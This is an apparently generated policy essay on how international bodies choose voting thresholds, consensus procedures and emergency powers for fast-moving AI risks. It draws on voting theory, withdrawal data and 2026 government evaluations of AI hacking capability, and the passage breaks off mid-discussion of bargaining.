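# Decision rules for international bodies facing fast-moving catastrophic risks

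## What a decision rule settles, and how fast AI risks move

An international organisation is a body that states create by agreement to do jointly what none of them can do well alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants or lending to governments in a financial crisis. Its members are sovereign, meaning that no higher authority can compel them, and most of them can leave. They therefore agree in advance on a decision rule, which sets out how the body will make decisions. The choice of rule matters a great deal when a danger spreads within days or weeks. A body that needs months to agree may act too late, but one that can overrule some of its members overnight may lose them, along with the means of carrying out its decision.

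Early international organisations required every member to agree, because governments believed that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough and informal note, describes how this changed. International technical unions began using majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, because unanimity was impractical and their work was narrow enough for states to give up their vetoes. At the end of the Second World War, the founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank gave larger economies more votes. Among 266 organisations of the post-war period, about 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting, although many applied different rules to different kinds of decision.

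### The parts of a decision rule

A decision rule sets who votes, how much each vote counts, and the threshold, which is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. Every member state votes in some bodies, while others leave decisions to a smaller council whose seats are elected or permanent. Votes may have equal or unequal weight, and abstentions may or may not count in the total used to calculate the share. The rule also sets the default, which is what happens if members reach no decision. Usually the existing situation continues, so in an emergency the harm continues too. A decision that passes may be legally binding on members or only a recommendation.

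A vote at the United Nations on 25 November 2026 shows how the details of a decision rule can determine the outcome. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The 79 were 58 percent of the delegations that voted yes or no, but only 43 percent of the 183 that took part. The draft passed because abstentions did not count. It would have failed under a two-thirds threshold, whether or not abstentions counted. The United States and the European Union had objected, and the United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations, so the states that voted no can ignore the result.

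A body decides by consensus when it adopts a text without a vote because no member formally objects, so a government with doubts can let the text through by keeping quiet. Unanimity is stricter because every member must say yes. A majority is more than half of the votes, and a supermajority is any higher threshold short of all the votes, such as two thirds or 85 percent. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually according to economic size or contribution. A double majority requires a proposal to win in two groups or by two measures. In the Council of the European Union, for example, most decisions need the support of 55 percent of the member states, and those states must represent 65 percent of the EU's population. A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal stops a decision. A veto lets a single member stop a decision, as each permanent member of the UN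 Security Council can.

Other provisions change what happens before the votes are counted. Delegated emergency power lets an official or a small body, authorized by the members in advance, act before the members decide. Under a reversed default, a measure takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. Members who dislike giving up that much control can add an expiry clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless they renew it.

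Suppose five states, A to E, belong to a body that can order a 90-day halt to the sale of an AI model. If votes followed economic size, A would have 45 votes, B 20, C 12, D 8 and E 15. Only A, B and C have companies that train advanced models. A laboratory reports that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks, and B proposes a halt. C and D support it, A opposes it and E abstains.

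| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 3 of 5 say yes | No halt |
| Consensus | A objects | No halt, unless A decides to keep quiet |
| Majority, one vote each | 3 of 5 | Halt |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 3 of 4 | Halt |
| Two thirds of all members | 3 of 5, and 4 needed | No halt |
| Weighted majority | 40 votes for, 45 against | No halt |
| Double majority: over half the members with AI companies, and over half of those without | 2 of 3, but only 1 of 2 | No halt |
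| Delegated emergency power | The body's director orders it; no vote yet | Halt at once |
| Reversed default, with a majority needed to stop the measure | 1 of 5 votes to stop it | Halt when the time for objections runs out |

Each member holds the same opinion in every row. The decision rule changes the result and whom B has to persuade. Under the weighted majority, the halt would pass if either A or E changed sides. Under the double majority, A's switch would not help, because the proposal fails without the vote of E, which has no AI companies. If the body kept the weights but raised the threshold to 85 percent, A and B would each hold a veto.

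### Timeliness and buy-in

A halt that passes by three votes to one may still achieve little if the company selling the model is in A and A's government declines to enforce it. So a decision rule has to meet two standards.

Timeliness is the time from the first warning to a decision that takes effect, relative to how fast the harm grows. If a harm doubles every $h$ days, a delay of $D$ days multiplies it by $2^{D/h}$. Four weeks of debate make a harm that doubles weekly sixteen times as large, but a harm that doubles yearly only about 5 percent larger. The number of days a voting rule takes is therefore a poor measure of the rule on its own. Some harms come from a single irreversible event, and then all that matters is whether the decision comes before it.

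Buy-in is the willingness of members to join a body, obey decisions they opposed, and stay. Disagreement over the decision rule can keep a state from joining. States set up the International Seabed Authority to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining. Forethought suggests, with some hesitation, that the United States stayed out because the Authority's members would not accept weighted voting in 1994.

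The threshold creates a tradeoff between the two standards. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach the threshold, and outvoting costs are the losses a member expects from decisions taken against its will. Drawing on the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, Forethought says that a higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers outvoting costs, because the majority can override fewer of them. How steep this tradeoff is depends on the danger, above all on its speed.

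### How fast dangerous AI capabilities have moved

Hacking has the best-dated record of any dangerous AI capability. Most of that record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and a model has to attack the whole network without human help, chaining many steps and recovering when one fails.

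On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The network was an easy target because it was small, weakly defended and unmonitored.

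OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Today dates AISI's report on it to 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. This is the time between two publications, and the gap inside the companies may have been smaller or larger. A later version of Mythos Preview then finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, as Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported. It also got through a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

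AISI meanwhile spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, follows many standard defensive practices, and has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

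The test had weaknesses. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, and no security team was there to notice the intrusion. Zorz adds that the engineers had disabled one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to reach. These weaknesses matter a lot in judging whether GPT-6.2 Astra could quietly take over a real company. They matter less in judging how fast capabilities are improving, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and made no progress, though more time or different prompting might have helped it. Irregular, a separate evaluator, also measured a large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks and from 17 to 39 percent on hard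 ones. Neither model solved a task in the top tier.

### Months for some steps, days for others

The capability itself grew over about seven months, from the announcement of a model that sometimes beat a weak network to AISI's November tests of one that always beat a hardened network. It also takes months to reach the general public. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, an open equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, so these dates are only a guide.

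That interval ends with an event that nobody can undo. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, monitor their use or stop others from removing the safeguards. A body that wants to prevent such a release has months to prepare, but it must decide before the weights are published.

Other steps took days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November and rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own scale. AISI published its report two weeks later. Before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out a Critical rating, so an attentive government had some notice. But an international body that waited for AISI's published results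 would have begun its decision process two weeks after OpenAI had announced the danger.

Attackers who learn of a software flaw also work in days or less. The security company Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the median time between finding a weakness and having a working attack was less than 24 hours, EconoTimes reported. The two medians are not comparable, because Rapid7 counted the days until officials listed a flaw as exploited, while Humphries was speaking of the first working attack.

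Real attacks have lagged behind the test results, though perhaps not by much. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform hacking within months, not years. By early November, experts had seen a surge in newly found flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using known weaknesses and cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), so the rise did not depend on Astra-class capabilities.

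If a body had taken up the matter on 7 April and needed eight months to agree, its measure would have come into force in early December, drafted for a model that beat a weak network three times in ten. Eight months is quick for a treaty negotiation. It might be fast enough for setting standards that adjust as models improve, but it is far too slow for stopping a particular release or containing a flaw that attackers already know about.

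### Four bodies with a record

Four bodies have had to decide on cross-border dangers, each under a different rule. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees inspections of civil nuclear programmes, has 35 member states and settles most questions by simple majority. The agency's members elect 22 of them, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The IMF, which lends to countries in economic distress, weights votes largely by economic size and requires 85 percent for changes to its charter and to members' shares, so the United States alone can block them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten their control schedules by double majority, through an adjustment that binds all of them without ratification. At the World Health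 Organization (WHO), the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the organisation's formal alert, without a vote by member states.

These bodies are comparable because each has had to act on incomplete or disputed technical evidence, and each depends on states that could withhold what it needs, whether access to nuclear sites, money, control over chemical factories or prompt news of an outbreak. An AI body would depend in the same way on the few states where companies train the leading models. The dangers also develop at very different speeds. The ozone layer thinned slowly, while epidemics and financial panics can worsen daily, and AI has shown both kinds of pace within a single year. The comparison is weakest on what is being governed, since none of the four bodies has had to govern a product that private companies replace every few months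 and that anyone can copy once it is out.

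## The theory of thresholds: delay, false alarms and being outvoted

States usually choose a body's threshold years before they know which emergencies it will face. Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), gave the standard economic account of how to make such a choice. They imagined a person who must pick a group's voting rule without knowing what the group will vote on, and asked how much that person would lose on average under each rule.

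Their answer weighs outvoting costs, which the book calls external costs, against decision costs. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, outvoting costs fall to zero at unanimity, because members will block any decision that would leave them worse off. Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity, where the last few members know that the rest need their votes and can hold out for concessions.

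Considering only one of the two costs leads to an extreme rule. If bargaining cost nothing, a rational person would always want unanimity, according to *The Rule of Unanimity*. If only bargaining mattered, the most efficient rule would be to let one person decide, as *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. At that threshold, requiring one more vote would add as much to the cost of bargaining as it would remove from the cost of being outvoted. Because these costs vary by subject, the best threshold will too, and a body can reasonably have several.

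### A price on delay

An emergency adds a third cost, the damage that the danger does while members bargain. Write $x$ for the threshold as a share of the votes, $O(x)$ for outvoting costs and $D(x)$ for decision costs. Let $T(x)$ be the number of days members need to reach the threshold, $H$ the size of the harm when the warning arrives, and $h$ the number of days in which it doubles. The best threshold then minimises

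$$O(x) + D(x) + H\left(2^{T(x)/h} - 1\right).$$

The last term, the added harm, grows with $x$, so it can only lower the best threshold. To illustrate by how much with invented numbers, let $O(x) = 75(1-x)^2$, $D(x) = 25x^2$, $H = 1$ and $T(x) = 60x^2$, so that half of the votes take 15 days to assemble, two thirds take 27 and unanimity takes 60.

| Harm doubles every | Best threshold | Days to reach it |
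|---|---|---|
| Never (no harm from delay) | 75% | 34 |
| 365 days | 75% | 34 |
| 30 days | 73% | 32 |
| 7 days | 55% | 18 |
| 3 days | 38% | 9 |

The threshold barely changes until the doubling time is much shorter than the bargaining time, and then it falls quickly. With weekly doubling, a body that waited for unanimity would let the harm grow to 380 times its original size, compared with about six times at the 55 percent threshold. The threshold in the last row creates another problem, because if 38 percent of the votes can adopt a measure, a different 38 percent can repeal it the next day. A body that needs to act that fast is better off authorizing somebody to act before the vote than lowering the threshold below half.

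The body can also shorten $T(x)$ directly. If having a draft measure ready and a standing channel for negotiation halved the time members needed at every threshold, the best threshold under weekly doubling would rise from 55 to 67 percent. Preparation thus protects the minority as well as saving time, and every member keeps its vote.

A single irreversible event, such as the publication of a model's weights, sets a deadline instead. With 30 days' warning and the same bargaining times, members can reach any threshold up to 71 percent in time. They should choose 71 percent, because they would want 75 percent if they had no deadline. With 10 days' warning, they can reach only 41 percent.

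These results all depend on the shape of the curves, which nobody has measured for an international AI body. The direction of the effect is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

### How often a proposal passes

Bargaining time depends on how many members favour action to begin with. Suppose each of $n$ members favours it with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least $k$ of them do is

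$$P(K \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ supporters, which is the number of ways to choose $i$ members times the probability that those members say yes and the rest say no. The IAEA Board has 35 members, so if $p$ is 0.6, on average 21 of them favour action. A simple majority needs 18 votes and a two-thirds majority needs 24.

| Votes needed | Each member decides separately | Five blocs of seven |
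|---|---|---|
| 18 (simple majority) | 89% | 68% |
| 24 (two thirds) | 20% | 34% |
| 35 (unanimity) | 1 in 58 million | 8% |

Moving from a simple majority to two thirds requires only six more votes, but it makes approval unlikely instead of likely, because the average level of support lies between the two thresholds. Unanimity is much harder to reach. Even if every member were 98 percent likely to agree, all 35 would do so only 49 percent of the time.

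It is often easier to change $p$ than $k$. If better evidence raised each member's probability of support from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance of reaching two thirds would rise from 20 to 97 percent. A body with a fairly high threshold can therefore act quickly when the evidence is clear and members have seen it. It will be slow when the evidence is mixed, as it may be in most cases in a new field.

The right-hand column shows the results when members vote in blocs of seven. Each bloc still favours action with probability 0.6, but the body now has only five independent opinions. Three blocs, with 21 votes, are enough for a simple majority, but a two-thirds majority takes four. Lopsided results in both directions are more common with so few independent opinions, so a simple majority is less reliable and high thresholds are more likely to be met than if members voted independently.

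A single large bloc matters even more. Twelve members who vote together are just enough to block a measure under the two-thirds rule, since the other 23 cannot reach the required 24 votes. Under a simple majority the twelve have no veto, but if they oppose a measure and everyone else decides separately, its chance of passing drops from 89 to 5 percent. The formal count of one vote each reflects little of this influence. Voting-power indices express it as a single number by measuring how often a member's vote is decisive.

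### When a panel should raise the alarm

A panel of experts votes on whether a danger is real, whereas the members considered so far vote on what they want. If the panel misses a real danger, the loss is $L$, and if it raises a false alarm, the loss is $F$. Let $r$ be the probability of danger before the panel looks at the evidence, and let each of the $n$ panel members be right with probability $q$, independently of the others.

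If $k$ judges say "danger", the probability of that pattern of votes is proportional to $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$ when the danger is real and to $(1-q)^k q^{n-k}$ when it is not. The panel should act when the expected loss from doing nothing exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

$$L\,r\,q^k(1-q)^{n-k} > F\,(1-r)\,(1-q)^k q^{n-k}.$$

Dividing both sides and taking logarithms gives the number of votes the panel needs:

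$$k > \frac{n}{2} + \frac{\ln\left[F(1-r)/(Lr)\right]}{2\ln\left[q/(1-q)\right]}.$$

The threshold starts at half the panel. The second term raises it when false alarms are harmful or dangers are rare, and lowers it when inaction would be very harmful. This term is smaller when judges are accurate, because each vote carries more information.

In a panel of 15 judges, about the size of the WHO committee that split over mpox in 2022, suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time and one warning in ten is real. If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 8.8 votes, so nine judges must say "danger". If a missed danger is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 6.1, so seven votes are enough, even though they are a minority of the panel. When exactly seven judges say "danger", the chance that the danger is real is only about 4.5 percent. The panel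 should still act, because when a missed danger is that much worse, any chance above about 1 percent justifies action.

Over 1,000 warnings, 100 of them real, the thresholds produce the following errors.

| Votes needed | Real dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 15 | 2 | 118 |
| 9 of 15 | 13 | 14 |
| 15 of 15 | More than 99 | Almost none |

If one missed danger is as bad as 100 false alarms, the errors under the seven-vote rule are as bad as about 270 false alarms, and those under the nine-vote rule as bad as about 1,320. But more than half of the seven-vote panel's alarms are false (118, against 98 real ones). Governments that had stopped profitable products 118 times without need might well start ignoring the panel. That loss of buy-in belongs in $F$, and could be the largest part of it. A panel that can order mild measures, such as a short delay for more testing, can reasonably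 use a much lower threshold than one whose only option is a ban.

If some judges are known to be more accurate than others, the same derivation gives a judge who is right with probability $q$ a weight of $\ln[q/(1-q)]$. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time should count 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70 percent of the time. This supports weighted voting on questions of fact, but with weights based on past accuracy rather than economic size.

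The formula's results depend heavily on the judges being independent. If fifteen independent judges all said "danger", the odds that the danger was real would be about 37,000 to 1. If all fifteen had read the same laboratory report, and the report was right 70 percent of the time, their agreement would count as a single vote and the probability of danger would be 21 percent. If a false alarm and a missed danger were equally bad, the panel should not act on even a unanimous vote in that case. Much of the public evidence on AI hacking comes from one institute, AISI, and the router mistake in its hardest test would have misled every government that relied on the result. A second laboratory that runs its own tests may help such a panel more than ten extra members would.

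Judges may also vote strategically, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in a 1998 article on jury verdicts. A vote matters only when it is decisive, so a careful judge considers what the other votes must be in that case. On the panel of 15, under unanimity, one vote is decisive only if the other 14 judges have all said "danger". If those 14 are voting honestly, the odds in favour of danger are about 6,750 to 1, even for a judge whose own evidence points the other way. That judge has good reason to ignore the evidence and vote yes. But every judge can reason this way, so they will not all vote honestly. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity could therefore convict more innocent people than majority rule, and that enlarging the jury did not eliminate this error.

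Their argument is weaker for a panel that talks before it votes. Judges who all want the right answer can share what they know, which leaves them nothing more to infer from the fact that their vote is decisive. Delegates who answer to governments are less likely to be candid, because a state whose company built the model has a reason to play down the danger and a state whose companies are behind has a reason to exaggerate it. It therefore makes sense to separate the finding of fact from the vote on how to respond, and to set a different threshold for each.

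### Whether the outvoted members comply

Buchanan and Tullock wrote about groups whose decisions take effect once made, but an international body can rarely force a government to comply. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), the economists Maggi and Morelli asked which voting rule survives under that condition. They had noticed that standard voting theory could not explain why so many organisations require unanimity, since some form of majority rule is almost always better when an outside authority enforces decisions.

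Their 2003 working paper has a simple example of why. Two countries can act together, and acting would bring one a net gain of 0.5 and the other a net loss of 0.2, for a combined gain of 0.3. Before either knows which it will be, both should agree to act whenever either wants to. But when it is time to act, the losing country would rather not take part. In the general model, Maggi and Morelli suppose that a joint action works only if every member participates. Each supporter gains $g$ and each opponent loses $\ell$. With outside enforcement, the best rule is to act whenever total gains exceed total losses, that is, when the share of supporters is above $\ell/(g+\ell)$.

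Without enforcement, an outvoted member compares what it would save by defecting today with what it would lose in later cooperation. The model assumes that one defection ends the cooperation for good. Majority rule then holds only if

$$\ell \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,U.$$

Here $U$ is a member's average benefit per decision under the rule, counting the votes it loses. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of benefit at the next decision. It is high when governments are patient, when they expect to stay in office, and when the body decides often. The fraction $\delta/(1-\delta)$ is the present value of one unit of benefit at every future decision. If the condition fails, unanimity is the best rule available, because no member has to do anything it voted against.

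Suppose each of five members favours a given action with probability 0.6, with $g = 0.6$ and $\ell = 0.7$. The action is worthwhile when more than 54 percent support it, so the best rule is three votes out of five. The total gain is 0.4 with three members in favour, 1.7 with four and 3 with five. Weighting these gains by their probabilities and dividing by five gives $U = 0.162$. Under unanimity the figure is 0.047, so majority rule is worth about three and a half times as much, provided that members comply. They will comply if $\delta/(1-\delta)$ is at least $0.7/0.162 = 4.3$, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.81.

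A body that took one decision a year, with a yearly $\delta$ of 0.75, would fail this test and should use unanimity. If the same governments took decisions every quarter, $\delta$ from one decision to the next would be 0.93, and majority rule would hold. An AI body that met only when a catastrophe threatened would be in the worst position, because its members would have little routine cooperation to lose. They would have more to lose if the body also handled everyday matters they valued, such as shared testing or warnings about software flaws.

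Even in a body that decides often, a government may defy a decision if the stakes are high enough. With quarterly decisions, future cooperation is worth about 2.2 to each member, so a government would accept an ordinary defeat that loses it 0.7 but defy a rare decision that loses it 3. Maggi and Morelli conclude that for a middle range of $\delta$ a body should decide low-stakes matters by majority and high-stakes matters by unanimity, and they note that the European Union does roughly this. This is awkward for AI emergencies, because an order to withdraw a leading company's best model is a high-stakes decision, and also the kind in which the delay that unanimity brings would do the most harm.

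A supermajority is a compromise between simple majority and unanimity, but in the five-member example, requiring four votes makes compliance harder, raising the necessary $\delta$ from 0.81 to 0.84. Members lose votes less often under the higher threshold, but when they do lose, the loss is still 0.7, and the body blocks some worthwhile actions that made membership valuable. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, every step towards unanimity gives a member some protection, whereas in Maggi and Morelli's, enforcement becomes no easier until the threshold reaches unanimity. Macé and Treibich, in *Repeated Majority Voting*, offer a different argument for supermajorities. They find that members who vote together repeatedly sometimes vote against their immediate preference for the group's long-term interest, and that this can make a supermajority the better rule.

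Maggi and Morelli also considered compensating outvoted members. This lets majority rule hold in a wider range of cases, but the winners may refuse to pay once they have got their way, and a member who secretly favours an action may vote against it to collect the payment. When $\delta$ is low enough, unanimity is still the best rule that members can sustain.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. One is that all members are equally likely to end up in the minority. A state that hosts the leading laboratories knows which side it will usually be on. Suppose one of the five members favours action with probability 0.2 while the others remain at 0.6. Its average benefit under majority rule becomes $-0.168$, so it would not comply however patient it was, and it would be better off if it had never joined. In this example, a member breaks even only if it expects to favour action at least 40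 percent of the time. The other four gain 0.169 each, so they could cover its expected loss by paying 0.042 each and still come out well ahead. In a body of this kind, majority rule may be possible only with payments or other benefits for the state that bears most of the burden.

The other doubtful assumption is that members would carry out the punishment. Ending all cooperation after one defection would hurt everyone, so members would be tempted to forgive. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the defector instead, which would hurt the remaining members only a little. That may be true of an organisation with many similar members. But if the defector is the country where the most capable models are trained, expulsion removes the member whose cooperation the others need most, so the threat is hard to believe.

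It also matters whether an action needs everyone to take part. In an extension of the model, Maggi and Morelli let those in favour act alone when there are enough of them and when outsiders do not share the benefits. Sharing patches for software flaws might work this way, but keeping a dangerous model's weights off the internet does not, because a single publisher can undo everyone else's efforts.

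### What organisations chose

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that every major voting system is unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to politics than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. In theory, they say, quadratic voting would do both. It lets members buy extra votes on issues they care about, at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. They concede that it may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

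According to Forethought's summary, they predict that in existing bodies similar states will choose lower thresholds than dissimilar ones, and patient states lower thresholds than impatient ones. They expect richer states to be more patient, so organisations made up only of rich states should have lower thresholds than mixed ones. Maggi and Morelli agree on patience and similarity. On similarity, they reason that states that think alike could live with unanimity, since they would seldom block one another, but that these states also gain more from cooperation. They therefore have more to lose by defecting, which makes majority rule safe.

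The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton collected the founding rules of 266 post-war organisations. Forethought reports how these organisations divide between majority, unanimity and weighted voting. The data fit the theory well on stakes. An organisation that deals with security is 48 percentage points more likely to require unanimity, other things equal. The probability of unanimity also falls with size, from around 50 percent with about five founding members to around 25 percent with 15 and close to zero above 40. Maggi and Morelli predicted that unanimous organisations would be smaller, but Buchanan and Tullock's theory implies the same, because bargaining is harder among 40 members than among five. The finding on size is therefore only weak evidence for one theory over the other.

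Neither of them covers the logic of weighted voting. Banks and funds are 76 percentage points more likely to use it, and organisations that manage trade in a commodity are 30 points more likely. These bodies cannot work without the money or market share of particular members, who can ask for extra votes as a condition of joining. States with leading AI companies could also ask for extra votes.

The prediction about rich states fits the evidence less well. The OECD, a club of 38 developed countries, decides by unanimity, and so does NATO. NATO's subject may explain its rule, but that explanation does not apply to most of the OECD's work. Two organisations are too few to test the prediction, and Blake and Payton did not test wealth directly. They did test whether it mattered how democratic the founders were, and found no significant effect. Their data record only the rule each organisation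 started with, so they cannot be used to test Maggi and Morelli's claim that organisations move from unanimity to majority as they grow and never move back.

### When states leave

If being outvoted drives members away, withdrawals should be more common where an organisation can overrule them. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on a record of 488 exits since 1914 across 534 organisations. About four fifths were voluntary withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions. States withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year worldwide, with no recent rise. Half of the states that left an organisation later rejoined it.

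The countries most likely to leave are those whose preferences have drifted away from the other members' and those that are losing power. The compliance condition roughly implies this, since a state that expects to lose most future votes gets little from staying. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between withdrawal and an organisation's authority, and no sign that states leave to escape tough enforcement. This is evidence against the common fear that states will leave any body strong enough to bind them, but it does not show that majority voting is harmless, because authority covers more than the voting rule.

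States choose which organisations to join and what powers to give them, so majority voting is most common where they expected losing a vote to be bearable. They also protect themselves by securing the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that clauses allowing members to leave freely are more common under majority or weighted voting than under unanimity. A low rate of withdrawal from such bodies is therefore partly the result of careful design, and we cannot infer from it what would happen if an AI body took a power to halt products and decided by simple majority.

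Whaling comes closer to that case. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority, and in 1982 it adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling under that rule. Canada left the same year. Iceland left in 1992 and came back in 2002, and Japan left in 2018 after many failed attempts to negotiate a change. The three-quarters threshold did not help states that expected to be in the losing minority every time. This pattern fits the unequal version of Maggi and Morelli's model better than the symmetric one, and it suggests that an AI body should worry more about a permanent minority than about states that occasionally lose a vote.

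Most exits are isolated, but the departure of a powerful state makes others more likely to follow. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states withdrew over the next five years, though von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that the eight may simply have shared Britain's complaints. Powerful states can also get results by threatening to leave. By the same researchers' count, about 90 percent of withdrawal threats are never carried out, and some of those threats work. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for itself, and stayed.

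Most organisations make a departing member wait six months to a year before its withdrawal takes effect, so a state that objected to a 90-day halt on a model would still be a member when the halt expired. It would have no reason to withdraw over that one decision when it could decline to enforce it, and that refusal would not be included in a count of exits.

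## Consensus: how it works and what it costs in time

A government that loses a vote can decline to carry out the result, so many bodies try to reach consensus instead of voting. Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations in the draft paper *What Consensus?* and found that more than 40 percent used consensus as a main rule by 2012. The share was 27 percent among organisations founded between 1945 and 1989, and 60 percent among those founded from 1990 to 2012. Blake and Payton counted consensus as unanimity, so their data do not show this rise.

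### From the first draft to the chair's last question

Talks at the WHO on sharing dangerous pathogens show how the procedure works. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement but postponed an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them.

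A negotiation of this kind usually starts with a draft from the chair. This gives the chair some power, since delegates then argue over the draft's wording, and an idea missing from it needs a sponsor to get in. Delegations propose changes, and disputed passages go into square brackets. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes an example from September in which the draft defined a "pathogen with pandemic potential" in one sentence, and a bracketed note after it listed what members still had to settle, including whether to exclude influenza viruses.

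Delegates remove most brackets in informal meetings, because nearly 200 delegations are too many to draft text together. The chair asks a few delegates, called co-facilitators, to lead small groups on particular articles. The PABS negotiators scheduled a week of such meetings in October 2026 to prepare wording for the formal session in November. By convention, no article is final until all of them are, so a delegation can withdraw a concession on one article if it loses on another. This lets delegations trade concessions, but it can also keep a nearly finished text open for a long time.

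When members seem close to agreeing on a text, the chair may use a silence procedure, circulating the text with a deadline for objections. If nobody objects, the text passes. A single objection "breaks the silence" and sends it back. In March 2020, when Covid-19 kept the UN General Assembly from meeting, its members agreed to decide this way, with at least 72 hours for objections. On 2 April they adopted a resolution calling for solidarity against the virus. Several members broke the silence on a rival Russian draft, which failed. Consensus can therefore work within days, at least for a non-binding text.

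In a formal meeting, the chair asks whether any member objects, waits a moment and, if none does, brings down the gavel. A government with doubts can read out its reservations afterwards without stopping the decision. Organizations differ in how many objections it takes to prevent consensus. In Gould's examples, one member can prevent it in the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, but the International Renewable Energy Agency treats a decision as consensual even if two members object. In a body of 190 members, each with an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, a text would pass 15 percent of the time under the Black Sea rule and 70 percent under the energy agency's.

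### What a holdout can extract

One member can hold up the others at any of these steps, by insisting on its brackets, refusing to accept the agenda or breaking the silence. It seldom has to object at the end, because a chair who expects an objection will not ask the meeting to decide. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it, as *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* (2017) explains.

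The price of a holdout's consent depends on who can better afford to wait. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two sides take turns proposing how to divide the gain from an agreement, and the gain shrinks with each round of delay. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the fractions of its value that remain to each side after one round. If side A proposes first, its share is

$$\frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}.$$

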